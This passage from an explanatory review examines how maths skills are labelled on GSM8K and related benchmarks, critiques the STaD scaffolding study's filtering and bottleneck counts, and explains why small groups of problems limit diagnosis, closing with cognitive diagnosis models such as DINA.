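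The paper reports 22 skill groups in the text, but its printed list has 20 and its chart of results by skill has 18. Some of the difference may come from duplicates, since the printed list includes both "percentage calculation" and "percentage calculations", and both "multiplication and addition" and "addition and multiplication". Merging the four obvious duplicate pairs in the list would leave 16 groups.

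The same procedure produced about 5,000 names for 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, ten times as many as for GSM8K. Didolkar and colleagues suggest that this reflects how much harder and more diverse MATH is. Comparing the two counts is more useful than looking at either alone, because the same labeller followed the same instructions both times. But advanced topics also tend to get longer, more specific names, so the tenfold difference may exaggerate the difference in variety.

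*AdaptMI* (He, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 skills for GSM8K, and the smaller model GPT-4o-mini could label each problem with up to five of them. The paper attributes its lists to Didolkar and colleagues, but most of the GSM8K skill names differ from theirs. Their list consists largely of operations and pairs of operations, while *AdaptMI*'s includes fractions, ratios, unit conversion, interest, profit and loss, and problems about time, speed and distance. The 14-skill list has labels for multiplication and division but none for addition or subtraction, which presumably fall under "basic arithmetics".

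The table applies three lists to the problem of Janet's ducks. The labels come from comparing each list with the problem, not from the studies.

| List | Labels allowed | Labels that fit the duck problem |
|---|---|---|
| Common Core (Lucy and colleagues) | Any number | Third-grade two-step problems, or fourth-grade problems with several steps |
| 18 to 22 skills (Didolkar and colleagues) | One | "Multiplication and subtraction", or "subtraction multiplication", or "arithmetic operations" |
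| 14 skills (He and colleagues) | Up to five | "Basic arithmetics" and "multiplication", and perhaps "problem solving" or "profit loss" |

Even with a fixed list, the labeller must make choices. The Common Core grade depends on whether the labeller counts two steps or three. Didolkar and colleagues' list has two names for the same pair of operations, so two labellers who agree completely about the mathematics could still choose different labels.

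As a list of skills grows, the labels can also shift from describing the calculation to describing the story. When An and colleagues had one model label the duck problem from a list of 10 skills, the last step, multiplying nine eggs by $2, came under rates and proportions. With a list of 20, the same step came under monetary cost and change. Under the longer list, a problem about nine lorry trips with 2 tonnes of gravel each would presumably not share a label with the egg step, even though both are solved by 9 × 2.

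Giving each problem only one label hides the other skills it requires. Didolkar and colleagues give an example in which Nancy half-fills an aquarium measuring 4 by 6 by 3 feet, her cat spills half the water, and Nancy then triples what is left. The volume is 72 cubic feet and the aquarium ends up three-quarters full, so the answer is 54 cubic feet. GPT-4 labelled this "volume calculation", although most of the difficulty is probably in the fractions. Didolkar and colleagues acknowledge that many problems need secondary skills and leave multiple labels to later work.

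The right label may also depend on the solver's method. A solver can add the eggs Janet uses (3 + 4) and subtract the total, or avoid addition by subtracting twice. Lucy and colleagues describe a lesson in which pupils work out 90 − 45, 270 − 45 and similar differences. The lesson is meant to help them notice that the first numbers are multiples of 90, but GPT-4 classed it as subtraction practice.

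This limits what the lists can show about coverage. When a list is built by reading GSM8K, a skill gets onto it because some problem seems to require it, so GSM8K covers essentially the whole list, just as it covers all of a list made up of the four operations. The counts of 18 and 14 skills reflect how finely two groups chose to sort the problems, not how many skills GSM8K contains.

### Do the labels pick out anything real?

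If skill labels capture something that affects a model's performance, worked examples with the right label should help it more than random ones. Didolkar and colleagues found that GPT-4 solved 94.3% of GSM8K's test problems with matched examples and 92.9% with random ones, a gap of about 19 problems. Matched examples did better for 11 of the 18 skills in the chart, but a result at least that good would occur about a quarter of the time if labels made no difference. On MATH, where GPT-4 had far more room to improve, it scored 53.9% with examples matched by skill and 50.3% with examples matched only by broad topic.

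He and colleagues tried matched examples on five small models and got worse results. On GSM8K, three of the models scored 4 to 6 points lower than with random examples, and the other two scored about half a point higher. In one model with 1.5 billion parameters, replacing a fixed set of examples with matched ones raised accuracy on hard GSM8K problems from 45.2% to 48.0% but lowered it on easy ones from 96.3% to 83.2%. He and colleagues argue that extra guidance distracts small models from problems they could already solve. That may be right, but the experiment can't rule out that some of the labels were poor.

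### How often labellers agree

Another way to check labels is to have two labellers work separately and compare the results. Didolkar and colleagues had three models label some competition problems. One problem asks how many different positive integers can be the difference between two members of the set from 1 to 16. Mixtral labelled it "counting", GPT-3.5 "counting and probability", and GPT-4 "counting and subtraction". All three labels are defensible, but a program that grouped problems by exact label would put this one in a different group depending on which model labelled it.

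Labellers agree more when they share a short list of labels, though still far from completely. *LearnOpt* (2026), a study of standardised exams, had two small language models tag the same 74 questions with identical instructions. They agreed on 50 (67.6%). Cohen's κ, which discounts agreement by chance, was 0.51, and most disagreements were between a few neighbouring categories. The study had no human labels for comparison, so it can't show which model was right more often.

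Studies differ on how closely models' ratings of word problems match people's. *EDUMATH* (2025) describes an automated judge, based on Google's Gemma 3 model, that rates word problems on several points, including whether they match a curriculum standard. The judge agreed with experts about as much as the experts agreed with one another. In *Elementary Math Word Problem Generation using Large Language Models* (2025), however, model judges were good at spotting incomplete sentences and unsafe topics but matched people poorly on whether a problem could be solved or suited its grade.

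The two studies used different models and instructions, which may explain the conflict. In both, the judge had an easier task than Lucy and colleagues' tagger, because it only had to decide whether a problem fitted one given standard or grade, while the tagger had to find the right few among 385 standards. Even on yes-or-no questions, Lucy and colleagues' models became less accurate as the wrong standards became more similar to the right ones.

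None of these comparisons used GSM8K. An and colleagues repeated their analysis with a second labelling model, but on a benchmark of date and time problems. On average, 3.7 of the five most frequent trouble spots matched. It is still unknown how often two careful labellers would agree on GSM8K's problems, and the answer would depend on the list of skills.

### What a solve rate can show about skills

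A high solve rate on GSM8K is no evidence that a model has skills that none of the problems require. This is one reason why models with equal GSM8K scores can score very differently on high-school problems.

For the skills that GSM8K does cover, the strength of the evidence depends on how many problems require each one. If a model solves all n problems that need some skill, and those problems are a random sample of their kind, the highest failure rate compatible with this result at the 95% level is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>. This limit is 1.2% for the 250 problems tagged with the most common standard, 4.8% for the 61 unit-conversion problems, and 63% for the three of those that involve length. A perfect record on those three is therefore very weak evidence that a model can convert lengths.

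Covering more skills would let a high solve rate support broader claims, but it would not in itself make the test hard. A benchmark with one simple problem for every K-5 standard would cover the whole primary curriculum, and current models would probably solve nearly all of it. A test can also become harder without covering more skills. Huang and colleagues lengthened the numbers in GSM8K's problems without changing the operations or the order of the steps, and Llama 2's solve rate fell from 38.7% to 13.6%.

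## Experiments that supply part of the solution

A skill label describes what a problem requires, but a wrong answer doesn't show which of those skills the model lacked. One way to find out is scaffolding, which means giving the model part of the written solution before it answers. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) describes testing GPT-2 this way on competition problems. The help could raise its accuracy, but the model still struggled when it had the whole solution except the final answer.

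An and colleagues published a systematic version of this kind of test, called Scaffolded Task Design (STaD), in April 2026. It aims to find where a model first goes wrong in a problem, across thousands of problems, without anyone reading them one by one.

### How the procedure works

STaD uses language models in three roles. A teacher prepares the problems, a judge marks the answers, and the target is the model under study.

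1. The teacher, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, splits a problem into steps and works out the result of each. The average GSM8K problem has 3.92 steps when split this way.
2. The teacher writes the scaffolded versions of the question, each of which supplies one more result than the version before. A problem with K steps gets K − 1 versions, because supplying the last step would give away the answer.
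3. The teacher answers all of its rewritten versions. If it gets any of them wrong, An and colleagues drop the problem.
4. The target answers the original question and, if it fails, attempts the rewritten versions. The first one it gets right gives its k.

The third step guards against the teacher's mistakes. A wrong intermediate result would put a false statement into the rewritten question, and the teacher would then be unlikely to reach the right answer.

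In one example from the teacher's instructions, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raise its value by 150%. The problem is to find his profit. His total spending is $130,000, the increase in value is $120,000, the new value is $200,000 and the profit is $70,000. With the first two steps supplied, the question includes the $130,000 total, the $120,000 increase and the original value of $80,000. It omits the repair cost, which is no longer needed.

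### Working out k for the duck problem

In the five-step version of the duck problem, the teacher writes four new questions. The table shows what each one supplies.

| Question | Newest result supplied | Calculations left |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 16 − 3, then 13 − 4, then 9 × 2 |
| Version 1 | The ducks lay 16 eggs | 16 − 3, then 13 − 4, then 9 × 2 |
| Version 2 | 13 eggs remain after breakfast | 13 − 4, then 9 × 2 |
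| Version 3 | 9 eggs remain after baking | 9 × 2 |
| Version 4 | 9 eggs are for sale | 9 × 2 |

The imaginary model had a k of 2 when the problem had three steps. It now fails the original question and the first two versions, then succeeds on the third, so its k is 3. Because k depends on how finely the teacher divides a problem, comparing it between problems is risky. For example, a k of 2 leaves one step in a three-step problem and four in a six-step problem.

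Version 1 only rewords the original question, so a model that failed the original and solved version 1 would have k = 1 in STaD without having received any new information. k also depends only on the first success, so a model that solved version 1 and then failed version 2 would still have k = 1, even though the extra help had apparently made it do worse.

### How the six models scored

The targets were small models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, two each from Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Meta's Llama 3 and IBM's Granite 3.3 families. They solved 78.4% to 93.6% of the GSM8K problems unaided. They solved 18.2% to 46.1% of the arithmetic questions in Test of Time, a benchmark about dates, durations and schedules, and 25.4% to 46.4% of Math-Hard, a set of competition-level problems. On GSM8K, there were only about 75 failures to examine for the best model and about 254 for the worst.

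Supplying steps raised the success rate on all three benchmarks. The method could not have lowered it, because the models attempt rewritten versions only of problems they have not already solved, and a success on any version counts. An and colleagues treat the rise only as a sign of which failures help can fix, not as an improvement in ability.

Help in the form of worked examples can also make a model miss problems it solves alone. *Investigating the Zone of Proximal Development of Language Models for In-Context Learning* (Cui and Sachan, 2025) tested eight Llama models on GSM8K with and without solved problems placed before the question. The worst-affected model missed about 14% of the test problems with the examples despite solving them alone. Intermediate results may be less distracting than worked examples, but if they are just as distracting, STaD would not detect the harm.

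An and colleagues also write that "over 90% of problems have k = 0 across all models" on GSM8K. This can't be right for the benchmark as a whole. The share with k = 0 is the unaided solve rate, which was 78.4% for the weakest model, 80.4% for Qwen2.5 3B and 83.1% for Granite 2B, so at most three of the six models can be above 90%.

The sentence may refer to a table of problems that share a skill combination. For GSM8K, the table has only 39 problems in three groups, and 15 of its 18 percentages are above 90%. Llama 3.2 3B, however, solved only 80.0% of one group and 85.7% of another unaided. The six models together failed 13 of their 234 attempts at the 39 problems, and help fixed 12 of those failures. If the accompanying claim that almost no GSM8K problem remains unsolved with help also comes from this table, it is based on those 13 failures. An and colleagues kept both the sentence and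 the table in the version that appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026.

### What the filter removed

The teacher failed at least one version of 143 of the 1,319 GSM8K problems, so the study used the other 1,176. To check whether this had biased the results, An and colleagues compared Granite 8B's scores before and after the filtering, which were 88.9% (1,172 problems solved) and 91.2% (1,073 solved). They considered the difference small and suggested that the filter had mostly removed ambiguous or noisy problems rather than especially hard ones.

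Subtracting one pair of counts from the other, however, shows that Granite 8B solved 99 of the 143 dropped problems, or 69%. The table gives the same calculation for all three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Original problems | Problems kept | Granite 8B's solve rate on kept problems | Its solve rate on dropped problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1,176 | 91.2% | 69.2% |
| Test of Time | 1,850 | 1,448 | 32.5% | 21.9% |
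| Math-Hard | 1,324 | 773 | 46.4% | 22.9% |

The overall GSM8K score moved by only 2.4 points because the filter dropped 11% of the problems. But those problems included 44 of Granite 8B's 147 failures (30%). For a study of why models fail, losing those failures matters more than a small change in the average.

Some of the dropped problems surely had faulty questions or answers, since Vendrow and colleagues found flaws in 9% of their GSM8K sample. Others may have been dropped because of their length. A two-step problem has one rewritten version, while a seven-step problem has six. If the teacher had an independent 97% chance of answering each version correctly, 97% of two-step problems would survive the filter but only 83% of seven-step ones. Longer GSM8K problems tend to be harder, so the filter would tend to remove harder problems even if nothing was wrong with them.

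An and colleagues also sorted the questions into 40 groups by meaning and compared the group sizes before and after filtering. The correlation for GSM8K was 0.89, which is good evidence that the filter kept the mix of subjects roughly the same. The correlation doesn't measure difficulty, because an easy problem and a hard one can both be about selling eggs. They warn that the Math-Hard problems may have become easier, and the same warning should apply to GSM8K.

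A separate check tested the quality of the steps by giving a strong model only the steps and their results, without the original question or the final answer, and having it try to work out that answer. The model succeeded on about 99% of the Test of Time and Math-Hard problems but only 87.5% of the GSM8K problems. The steps apparently left out something the solution needed for about one GSM8K problem in eight.

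### Which steps the models needed

An and colleagues call the skills in a set of steps a bottleneck when a model fails a problem but solves it once those steps are supplied. On GSM8K the most frequent bottlenecks were using unit rates (7 to 35 cases, depending on the model), extracting quantitative data from the text (10 to 22) and sequential quantity tracking (7 to 21). They describe these counts as relatively low and conclude that no single skill strongly blocks progress.

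GSM8K's bottleneck counts are low partly because there were few failures. Granite 8B failed 103 of the GSM8K problems that survived the filter, and its most common bottleneck, unit rates, appeared 13 times, or in 12.6% of the failures. On Test of Time it failed 978 problems, and its most common bottlenecks appeared 59 times each, or in 6.0%. The benchmarks have different skill lists, so the higher share on GSM8K doesn't prove that its failures are more concentrated, but the low counts don't show that they are spread across many skills either.

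The three leading bottlenecks are also the first three skills in the study's list of GSM8K's most common skills. A skill that appears in more steps has more chances to become a bottleneck, even if models find it no harder than any other. A fairer measure would divide each skill's bottleneck count by the number of failed problems in which the skill appears.

Supplying steps in order can also misidentify the skill a model lacks. When the imaginary model needs three steps of the duck problem, those steps are labelled "extracting quantitative data", "sequential quantity tracking" and "sequential quantity tracking" again. An and colleagues merge repeated labels, so the bottleneck becomes extraction plus tracking, even though the model could find the number 16 in the text and failed because it couldn't subtract. The first step's skill is part of every bottleneck, whether or not it caused the failure,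 and the last step's skill is never included because no version supplies that step. An and colleagues acknowledge that adding help cumulatively makes it harder to attribute a failure to a particular skill.

The main argument given for supplying part of the solution is that models with similar scores can have different weaknesses. On Test of Time, for example, Qwen2.5 3B and Granite 8B both solved about 32% of the problems. But on 65 scheduling problems that required the same sequence of skills, when both models were given every step but the last, Qwen still failed 23% and Granite 8%.

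The example from GSM8K is weaker. Granite 2B solved more of the problems than Qwen2.5 3B (83.1% against 80.4%), but Qwen did better when An and colleagues tested the skills one at a time. The table compares the two models on six skills.

| Skill | Times a bottleneck, Qwen2.5 3B | Times a bottleneck, Granite 2B | Tested alone, Qwen2.5 3B | Tested alone, Granite 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using unit rates | 33 | 24 | 82% | 75% |
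| Extracting quantitative data | 22 | 18 | 25% | 11% |
| Sequential quantity tracking | 16 | 11 | 70% | 66% |
| Multi-digit multiplication and division | 9 | 10 | 90% | 73% |
| Performing operations with fractions | 8 | 4 | 70% | 60% |
| Proportional reasoning | 8 | 6 | 77% | 57% |

The two models have almost the same bottlenecks in almost the same order. Granite's counts are mostly a little lower, as expected, since it has about 199 failures and Qwen has 231. The claim that the models have different weaknesses on GSM8K therefore depends on the tests of single skills, which have their own problems.

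### Skills tested one at a time

For these tests, An and colleagues gave the models individual steps and recorded their accuracy on each skill. The models scored between 60% and 95% on most of the GSM8K skills, but between 11% and 29% on extracting quantitative data from text.

The test of whether models can find the numbers in a word problem is almost certainly flawed. Granite 8B scored 19% on it but solved 91% of the word problems, which it could not have done reliably without finding their numbers. The study even describes extraction as something that Qwen2.5 3B "handles reliably", although that model scored 25%.

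The cause of the failures is less clear, because the paper's appendix has the prompts for the other stages but not for this one. Leaving out the story would have made a step such as "determine the total number of eggs produced each day" impossible to answer, but it would have caused the same trouble with quantity-tracking steps such as "subtract the four eggs used for muffins from the remaining eggs", and those scored 66% to 77%. The models may instead have seen the whole story and answered its question, giving 18 where the test expected 16. Or the answer to an extraction step may often be a list of facts, which the judge would have to match with the teacher's own list. Reading a few dozen of the failed answers would probably show the cause.

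Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, give another reason to doubt the low scores. They tested writing the right expression for GSM8K and SVAMP problems separately from calculating its value. When Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models had to answer without writing out steps, calculation limited them far more than writing the expression did. A model that couldn't find the numbers in a story would also fail to write the expression. Four of the six models in the STaD study come from the same two families.

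The other single-skill scores also look too low. Granite 8B averaged 76% across the 15 most common GSM8K skills. If each step of a four-step problem had an independent 76% chance of success, the model would solve 0.76<sup>4</sup>, or 33%, of such problems, far below its actual 91%. An and colleagues argue that testing skills separately overestimates what a model can do when it has to combine them, but on GSM8K it leads to an underestimate.

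### Whether the supplied step explains the success

A model that solves a problem after receiving the first two results may have been unable to work them out itself, or it may only have needed a second attempt. Jain, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *First-Step Advantage*, had several models answer GSM8K's test problems up to 35 times each and checked whether any of the answers was right. Mistral 7B was nearly 50 points behind GPT-4 with one attempt, but less than 10 points behind with 35. Some of the later successes will have been lucky, but Mistral could evidently solve many of the problems it missed the first time.

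STaD gives a model a new attempt with each rewritten version of a problem, and an average GSM8K problem has about three versions. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem, fails it once, and gets no benefit from the supplied results, it would still solve at least one of three versions 87.5% of the time. STaD would record a bottleneck in those cases.

An and colleagues ran a control experiment to show that the supplied results caused the improvement in accuracy. They took problems that a model had solved only with help and replaced the supplied values with uninformative placeholders. Accuracy fell from 100%, which the choice of problems guaranteed, to 7.6% for Qwen2.5 7B, 14.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and 13.3% for Granite 8B.

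They ran this control only on Test of Time. Granite 8B fails two-thirds of the problems there, probably in many cases because it can't solve them. On GSM8K it fails fewer than one in ten, and a larger share of those failures may be slips that a second attempt would correct. The 13.3% is therefore a poor guide to how often rewording alone would help on GSM8K.

The placeholders may also have made some questions impossible. Josh's rewritten question no longer mentions the $50,000 of repairs, so replacing the $130,000 and the $120,000 with placeholders leaves only the original price, which isn't enough to calculate the profit. Low accuracy on such questions shows that a model needs the missing numbers, but not that it needed someone else to calculate them. A better control would be to reword each failed question without supplying results or removing facts, then count how many the models solve.

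Another result suggests that supplied answers can help for reasons unrelated to the missing step. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, paired unrelated competition problems, so the answer to the first was no use in solving the second. Four DeepSeek models solved 36.2% of the second problems when the prompt left out the first problem, and 57.2% when it included the first problem's answer. The instructions also differed between the two prompts, so the irrelevant answer may not have caused all of the gain, or any of it. But a 21-point gain from a prompt change that gave no mathematical help is a reason to be careful with smaller gains from prompts that do contain help.

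### Other hints and combinations

Jain and colleagues also gave the small model the first step of a solution written by a larger model. In one problem, a tube holds 105 grams of toothpaste. Anne's father uses 3 grams per brushing, her mother 2, and Anne and her brother 1 each, and everyone brushes three times a day. The hint was that Anne and her brother together use 2 grams. The small model then had to work out that the family uses 7 grams per brushing and 21 a day, so the tube lasts five days.

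The table shows GSM8K scores without help, with a first step from GPT-4, and with a method in which the small model generates a question about how to begin before it starts solving.

| Model | No help | First step from GPT-4 | Asks itself a question first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 7.5% | 17.8% | 8.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 10.5% | 23.3% | 15.1% |
| OLMo 7B | 13.6% | 37.9% | 19.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 40.3% | 49.5% | 45.5% |
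| Gemma 7B | 46.6% | 63.5% | 48.2% |
| Phi-3-mini | 77.0% | 80.3% | 78.9% |

The first step rarely gave away the answer, since its result differed from the final answer in 999 of 1,000 training problems checked. The gains are large for some models, but the first step fixed only 11% to 32% of each model's failures, after subtracting new mistakes it caused. STaD can fix more because it keeps supplying steps until only one is left.

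The hint also had to come from a better solver. Phi-3-mini's score fell from 77.0% to 75.1% when Llama 2 70B, which is worse at GSM8K, wrote the first step. Every model in the table also improved when it prompted itself with a question, without outside information. For Mistral, this gain was more than half as large as the gain from GPT-4's help.

These models are now old, and all but Phi-3-mini solved fewer than half of the problems unaided. The experiment shows how hints affect models for which GSM8K is hard.

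Cui and Sachan sorted GSM8K problems in a way that closely resembles k. They divided them into problems a model solves alone, problems it solves only after seeing worked examples, and problems it never solves. For each problem, they chose the examples that made the correct answer most probable. This requires already knowing the answer, so the second group shows roughly the most that examples could achieve.

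Cui and Sachan then measured how much these sets overlap between models, dividing the number of shared problems by the size of the smaller set. The average overlap was 0.84 for problems solved alone, 0.58 for those solved with examples and 0.42 for those never solved. They conclude that models largely agree on what they can already do and differ in what they can do with help.

Part of this pattern would arise by chance, because large sets overlap more than small ones. If two models each solved a random 80% of problems, their expected overlap would be 0.80 on successes and 0.20 on failures. So an overlap of 0.42 between small sets of unsolved problems could be stronger evidence of shared difficulty than 0.84 between large sets of solved ones. Comparing the overlaps requires knowing the sizes of the sets.

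Another experiment adds steps instead of removing them. *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (2024) tests models on pairs of GSM8K test problems, joined so that the answer to the first becomes a number in the second. A model that solves 90% of the first problems and 90% of the second should solve 81% of the pairs if joining them adds no difficulty. Most models solved fewer pairs than this calculation predicts, and the shortfall was larger for small, cheap and maths-specialised models. The researchers attribute the shortfall to distraction by the extra text and weak reasoning on the second problem, and they rule out leaked test questions as the cause.

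Results on the paired problems are better evidence than STaD's GSM8K results that models can fail at a combined problem even when they can solve each part. The experiment measures success on each part with ordinary GSM8K problems, so it doesn't rely on tests of single skills. Models also fail more often on the longer problems, which gives more failures to study. But each part is a whole word problem, so a shortfall on the pairs doesn't show which skills within them the models struggled to combine.

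## Why skill combinations are hard to study on GSM8K

To find out which skills a model struggles to combine, one could group problems that need the same skills in the same order and count how often the model fails each group. An and colleagues tried this with the skill labels from their scaffolding study. They found groups large enough to compare on Test of Time, a benchmark about dates and schedules, but their largest group on GSM8K had 15 of 1,176 problems. They decided that too few GSM8K problems shared a combination for a similar analysis.

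They attribute this to "higher structural diversity", meaning that GSM8K's problems combine skills in many ways. The groups could also be small because the skill list is so long that similar problems get different labels, the test is too small, or the labeller is inconsistent. A shorter list or a more careful labeller would fix some of this, but relabelling can't help if the problems really are that different.

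### How often problems match

The table shows the three largest groups in each benchmark. The last column gives the chance that two problems picked at random fall into the same one of those groups.

| Benchmark | Problems | Skills in the list | Average steps | Largest groups | Chance that two problems match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test of Time | 1,448 | 20 | 4.59 | 65, 61, 41 | 1 in 220 |
| GSM8K | 1,176 | 40 | 3.92 | 15, 14, 10 | 1 in 2,900 |
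| Math-Hard | 773 | 20 | 5.48 | 12, 11, 9 | 1 in 1,900 |

The real chances are somewhat higher, because smaller groups also contain matching pairs. Dataset size explains little of the difference, though. If Test of Time had only as many problems as GSM8K, its largest group would still have about 53. Math-Hard has the smallest groups, but relative to its size it has slightly more repetition than GSM8K.

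Each of the 15 problems in GSM8K's largest group requires the solver to calculate three totals from unit rates and add them. A problem of this kind might ask for the cost of three pens at $2 each, four pads at $5 each and two rulers at $1 each, which is 6 + 20 + 2 = $28. The 14 problems in the next group require only two steps of quantity tracking. The ten in the last group require the solver to extract numbers from the text, reason about proportions and then track a quantity.

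In each of Math-Hard's three largest groups, every step has the same skill label, such as combinatorial counting. These groups therefore can't show how a model combines skills.

### Counting the possible combinations

A longer skill list allows far more combinations. If each step of a four-step problem can have any of 40 labels, and order doesn't matter, there are (40 × 41 × 42 × 43) / 24 = 123,410 combinations. With five labels, there are (5 × 6 × 7 × 8) / 24 = 70.

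| Skills in the list | Combinations of four steps, any order | Sequences of four steps, in order | GSM8K problems per combination, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70 | 625 | 16.8 |
| 10 | 715 | 10,000 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 8,855 | 160,000 | 0.13 |
| 40 | 123,410 | 2,560,000 | 0.01 |

With 40 skills, GSM8K has about one problem for every hundred combinations, even if order doesn't matter. A set of about a thousand problems is too small to cover each combination once, let alone several times.

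GSM8K problems are not spread evenly across skill combinations. If every problem had four steps and every combination were equally likely, only about six pairs of problems would match. But the largest group alone contains 105 matching pairs, so the writers used some familiar structures, such as the shopping bill, much more often than chance would predict.

### Janet's ducks under four lists

An and colleagues labelled the five steps of the duck problem with skill lists of four lengths. The table shortens some of the names.

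| Step | 5 skills | 10 skills | 20 skills | 40 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the number of eggs | Language comprehension | Turning a story into maths | Interpreting word problems | Extracting data from text |
| Take away the breakfast eggs | Quantity tracking | Quantity tracking | Basic arithmetic | Quantity tracking |
| Take away the muffin eggs | Quantity tracking | Quantity tracking | Basic arithmetic | Quantity tracking |
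| Find the eggs left to sell | Quantity tracking | Quantity tracking | Quantity tracking | Determining what remains |
| Multiply by the price | Unit conversion and rates | Rates and proportions | Monetary cost and change | Using unit rates |

Suppose that in another problem Omar has 16 hours of leave, uses 3 in May and 4 in June, and wants to know how many minutes he has left. The answer is 9 × 60 = 540. With the list of five skills, the last step would presumably count as unit conversion and rates, so this problem would have the same combination of skills as the one about Janet's ducks. The list of 40 has a separate skill for converting between time units, so the two problems would have different combinations.

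The shorter list makes the group larger by ignoring a difference that may matter. Huang and colleagues found that unit conversion was a particular weakness of the 7-billion-parameter models they tested. A model that could solve problems about selling eggs but not convert hours would get a middling score on the combined group, and the score would not show why.

An and colleagues chose 40 skills for GSM8K after comparing lists of 5, 10, 20 and 40. They looked at how evenly the labeller used the skills, how many steps fitted no skill on the list, how similar the skill names were, and whether the labels seemed too broad or too narrow for example problems. They judged lists of up to 20 too coarse for GSM8K, but found 20 enough for the other two benchmarks. These are sensible criteria for a readable list of skills, but none measures how many problems would share a combination of skills.

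### Why GSM8K's groups are so small

The longer skill list must account for part of the difference between GSM8K and Test of Time, but it can't account for all of it, because Math-Hard also had only 20 skills and its groups were about as sparse as GSM8K's. Math-Hard problems have more steps, though, and each extra step multiplies the number of possible combinations. With 20 skills, five steps allow 42,504 combinations and six allow 177,100, which is about the same range as four steps allow with 40 skills.

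Test of Time's problems are also longer than GSM8K's, but they repeat much more. All three of its largest groups end with the same step, writing the answer in JSON format, which adds no variety. The questions also look repetitive. One gives the hours when Brandon and Levi are free and asks how many half-hour meetings they could have if each must start on the hour or half hour. Changing the names and times would produce another question with the same solution steps. If the benchmark's makers built many questions this way, large groups would be a natural result.

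GSM8K's makers barred writers from reusing a setting and filtered out near-duplicates such as the problems about soda and pens. Math-Hard's problems come from mathematics competitions, where setters have good reason to avoid repeating themselves. On this evidence, An and colleagues are probably right that GSM8K is more structurally diverse than Test of Time.

Group sizes of 15, 14 and 10 probably make the problems look more varied than they are, because similar problems can end up in different groups. The 40-skill list has at least three labels that fit the sale of Janet's eggs: using unit rates, finding a total cost from a price per item, and turning "per" statements into multiplication. If a labeller gives each step its usual label 80% of the time, only 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or 41%, of four-step problems will have the usual label at every step. A group that should contain 37 problems would then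 appear to contain about 15.

Problems of the same type can also end up in different groups because the teacher model divides them into steps differently. Brandon and Levi's question has one overlap step, two steps for counting meeting slots, and a formatting step. The 65 problems in Test of Time's largest group have two overlap steps, followed by the same three steps. The question is evidently of the same type, but the teacher found the overlap in one step instead of two, so its combination is different.

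To measure how much each explanation contributes, one could label all three benchmarks with lists of the same length, repeat the labelling with a second model, and count the matching pairs each time. An and colleagues already have labels from all four list lengths for each benchmark, so part of the work would require only counting.

### What 15 problems can show

Four of the six models in the scaffolding study solved 14 of the 15 problems in GSM8K's largest group. With so few problems, that 93.3% score is compatible with a true solve rate of anywhere from about 70% to 99%. Llama 3.2 3B solved 12 of the 15, which is compatible with a true rate of 55% to 93%. Two models that were equally good at these problems and made four mistakes between them, as Llama and any one of those four did, would differ by at least two mistakes about 60% of the time.

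Small groups of problems also produce false alarms. Suppose a model has a true solve rate of 95% on each of 100 combinations and tries 15 problems of each. It will solve 12 or fewer by chance on about four of the combinations. A researcher looking for the model's worst combinations would find those four, but the model would probably do as well on new problems of those kinds as on any others.

At a 95% solve rate, a researcher needs about 200 problems to see ten failures, and that result is compatible with a true failure rate of 2.7% to 9.0%. Seeing ten failures takes about 330 problems at a 97% solve rate and 1,000 at 99%. Showing that a model does worse on one skill combination than another is harder still. If the true solve rates are 95% and 90%, a researcher needs about 430 problems of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

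Faulty questions and answer keys raise these numbers further, since they caused nearly half of models' errors in Vendrow and colleagues' GSM8K sample. If the same held for a group of 200 problems, only about five of the ten failures would be real mistakes by the model.

Skill combinations are easier to study on Test of Time than on GSM8K because Test of Time has larger groups and the models fail more often. Qwen2.5 3B failed 61 of the 65 problems in the largest group without help, while all six models together had 13 failures across GSM8K's three groups.

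### Estimating skills without matching problems

Schools have a similar problem, because a test that diagnoses a pupil's weaknesses can't include 200 questions on every combination of skills. Psychologists developed statistical methods called cognitive diagnosis models for such tests. They estimate whether a person has each skill from all the questions that need it, whatever other skills those questions need.

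The method starts with a table called a Q-matrix, which has a row for each question and a column for each skill. A 1 means the question needs the skill. The Q-matrix below covers four familiar problems, with the basic operations as skills.

| Problem | Add | Subtract | Multiply | Divide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loaves (9 × 2) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Natalia's clips (48 ÷ 2, then add 48) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
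| Janet's ducks | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The 60-minute phone call | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The simplest version is DINA, short for "deterministic input, noisy 'and' gate". As Gu and Xu (2017), in *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability*, describe it, a person either has a skill or lacks it, and must have every skill that a question needs to be capable of answering it. Having extra skills doesn't make up for a missing one. The model then allows for two kinds of luck:

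- With every needed skill, the person answers correctly with probability 1 − s, where s is the question's slip rate.
- Without at least one of them, the person still answers correctly with probability g, the question's guess rate.

Suppose s is 5% and g is 2% for every problem in the table. A language model that can't subtract would miss both the duck problem and the phone call problem 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 96% of the time. A model with all four skills would miss both 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. Missing both is therefore nearly 400 times more likely if the model can't subtract, even though the two problems need different combinations of skills.

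### When the skills can be recovered

The method can fail even with unlimited data, because two different sets of skills and error rates may predict the same answers. Gu and Xu proved which Q-matrices avoid this in DINA. Each skill needs at least three questions that require it, including at least one that requires only that skill. After setting aside one single-skill question for each skill, no two skills may be required by exactly the same remaining questions.

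They illustrated the danger with a simulated test of ten questions and two skills. One question needed only the first skill, one needed only the second and eight needed both, so the last condition failed. With 100,000 simulated test takers, two sets of estimates fitted the answers equally well. One set put the guess rate at 20% for each of the first two questions, while the other put it at 32% for the first and 5% for the second. More test takers would not have settled which set was right.

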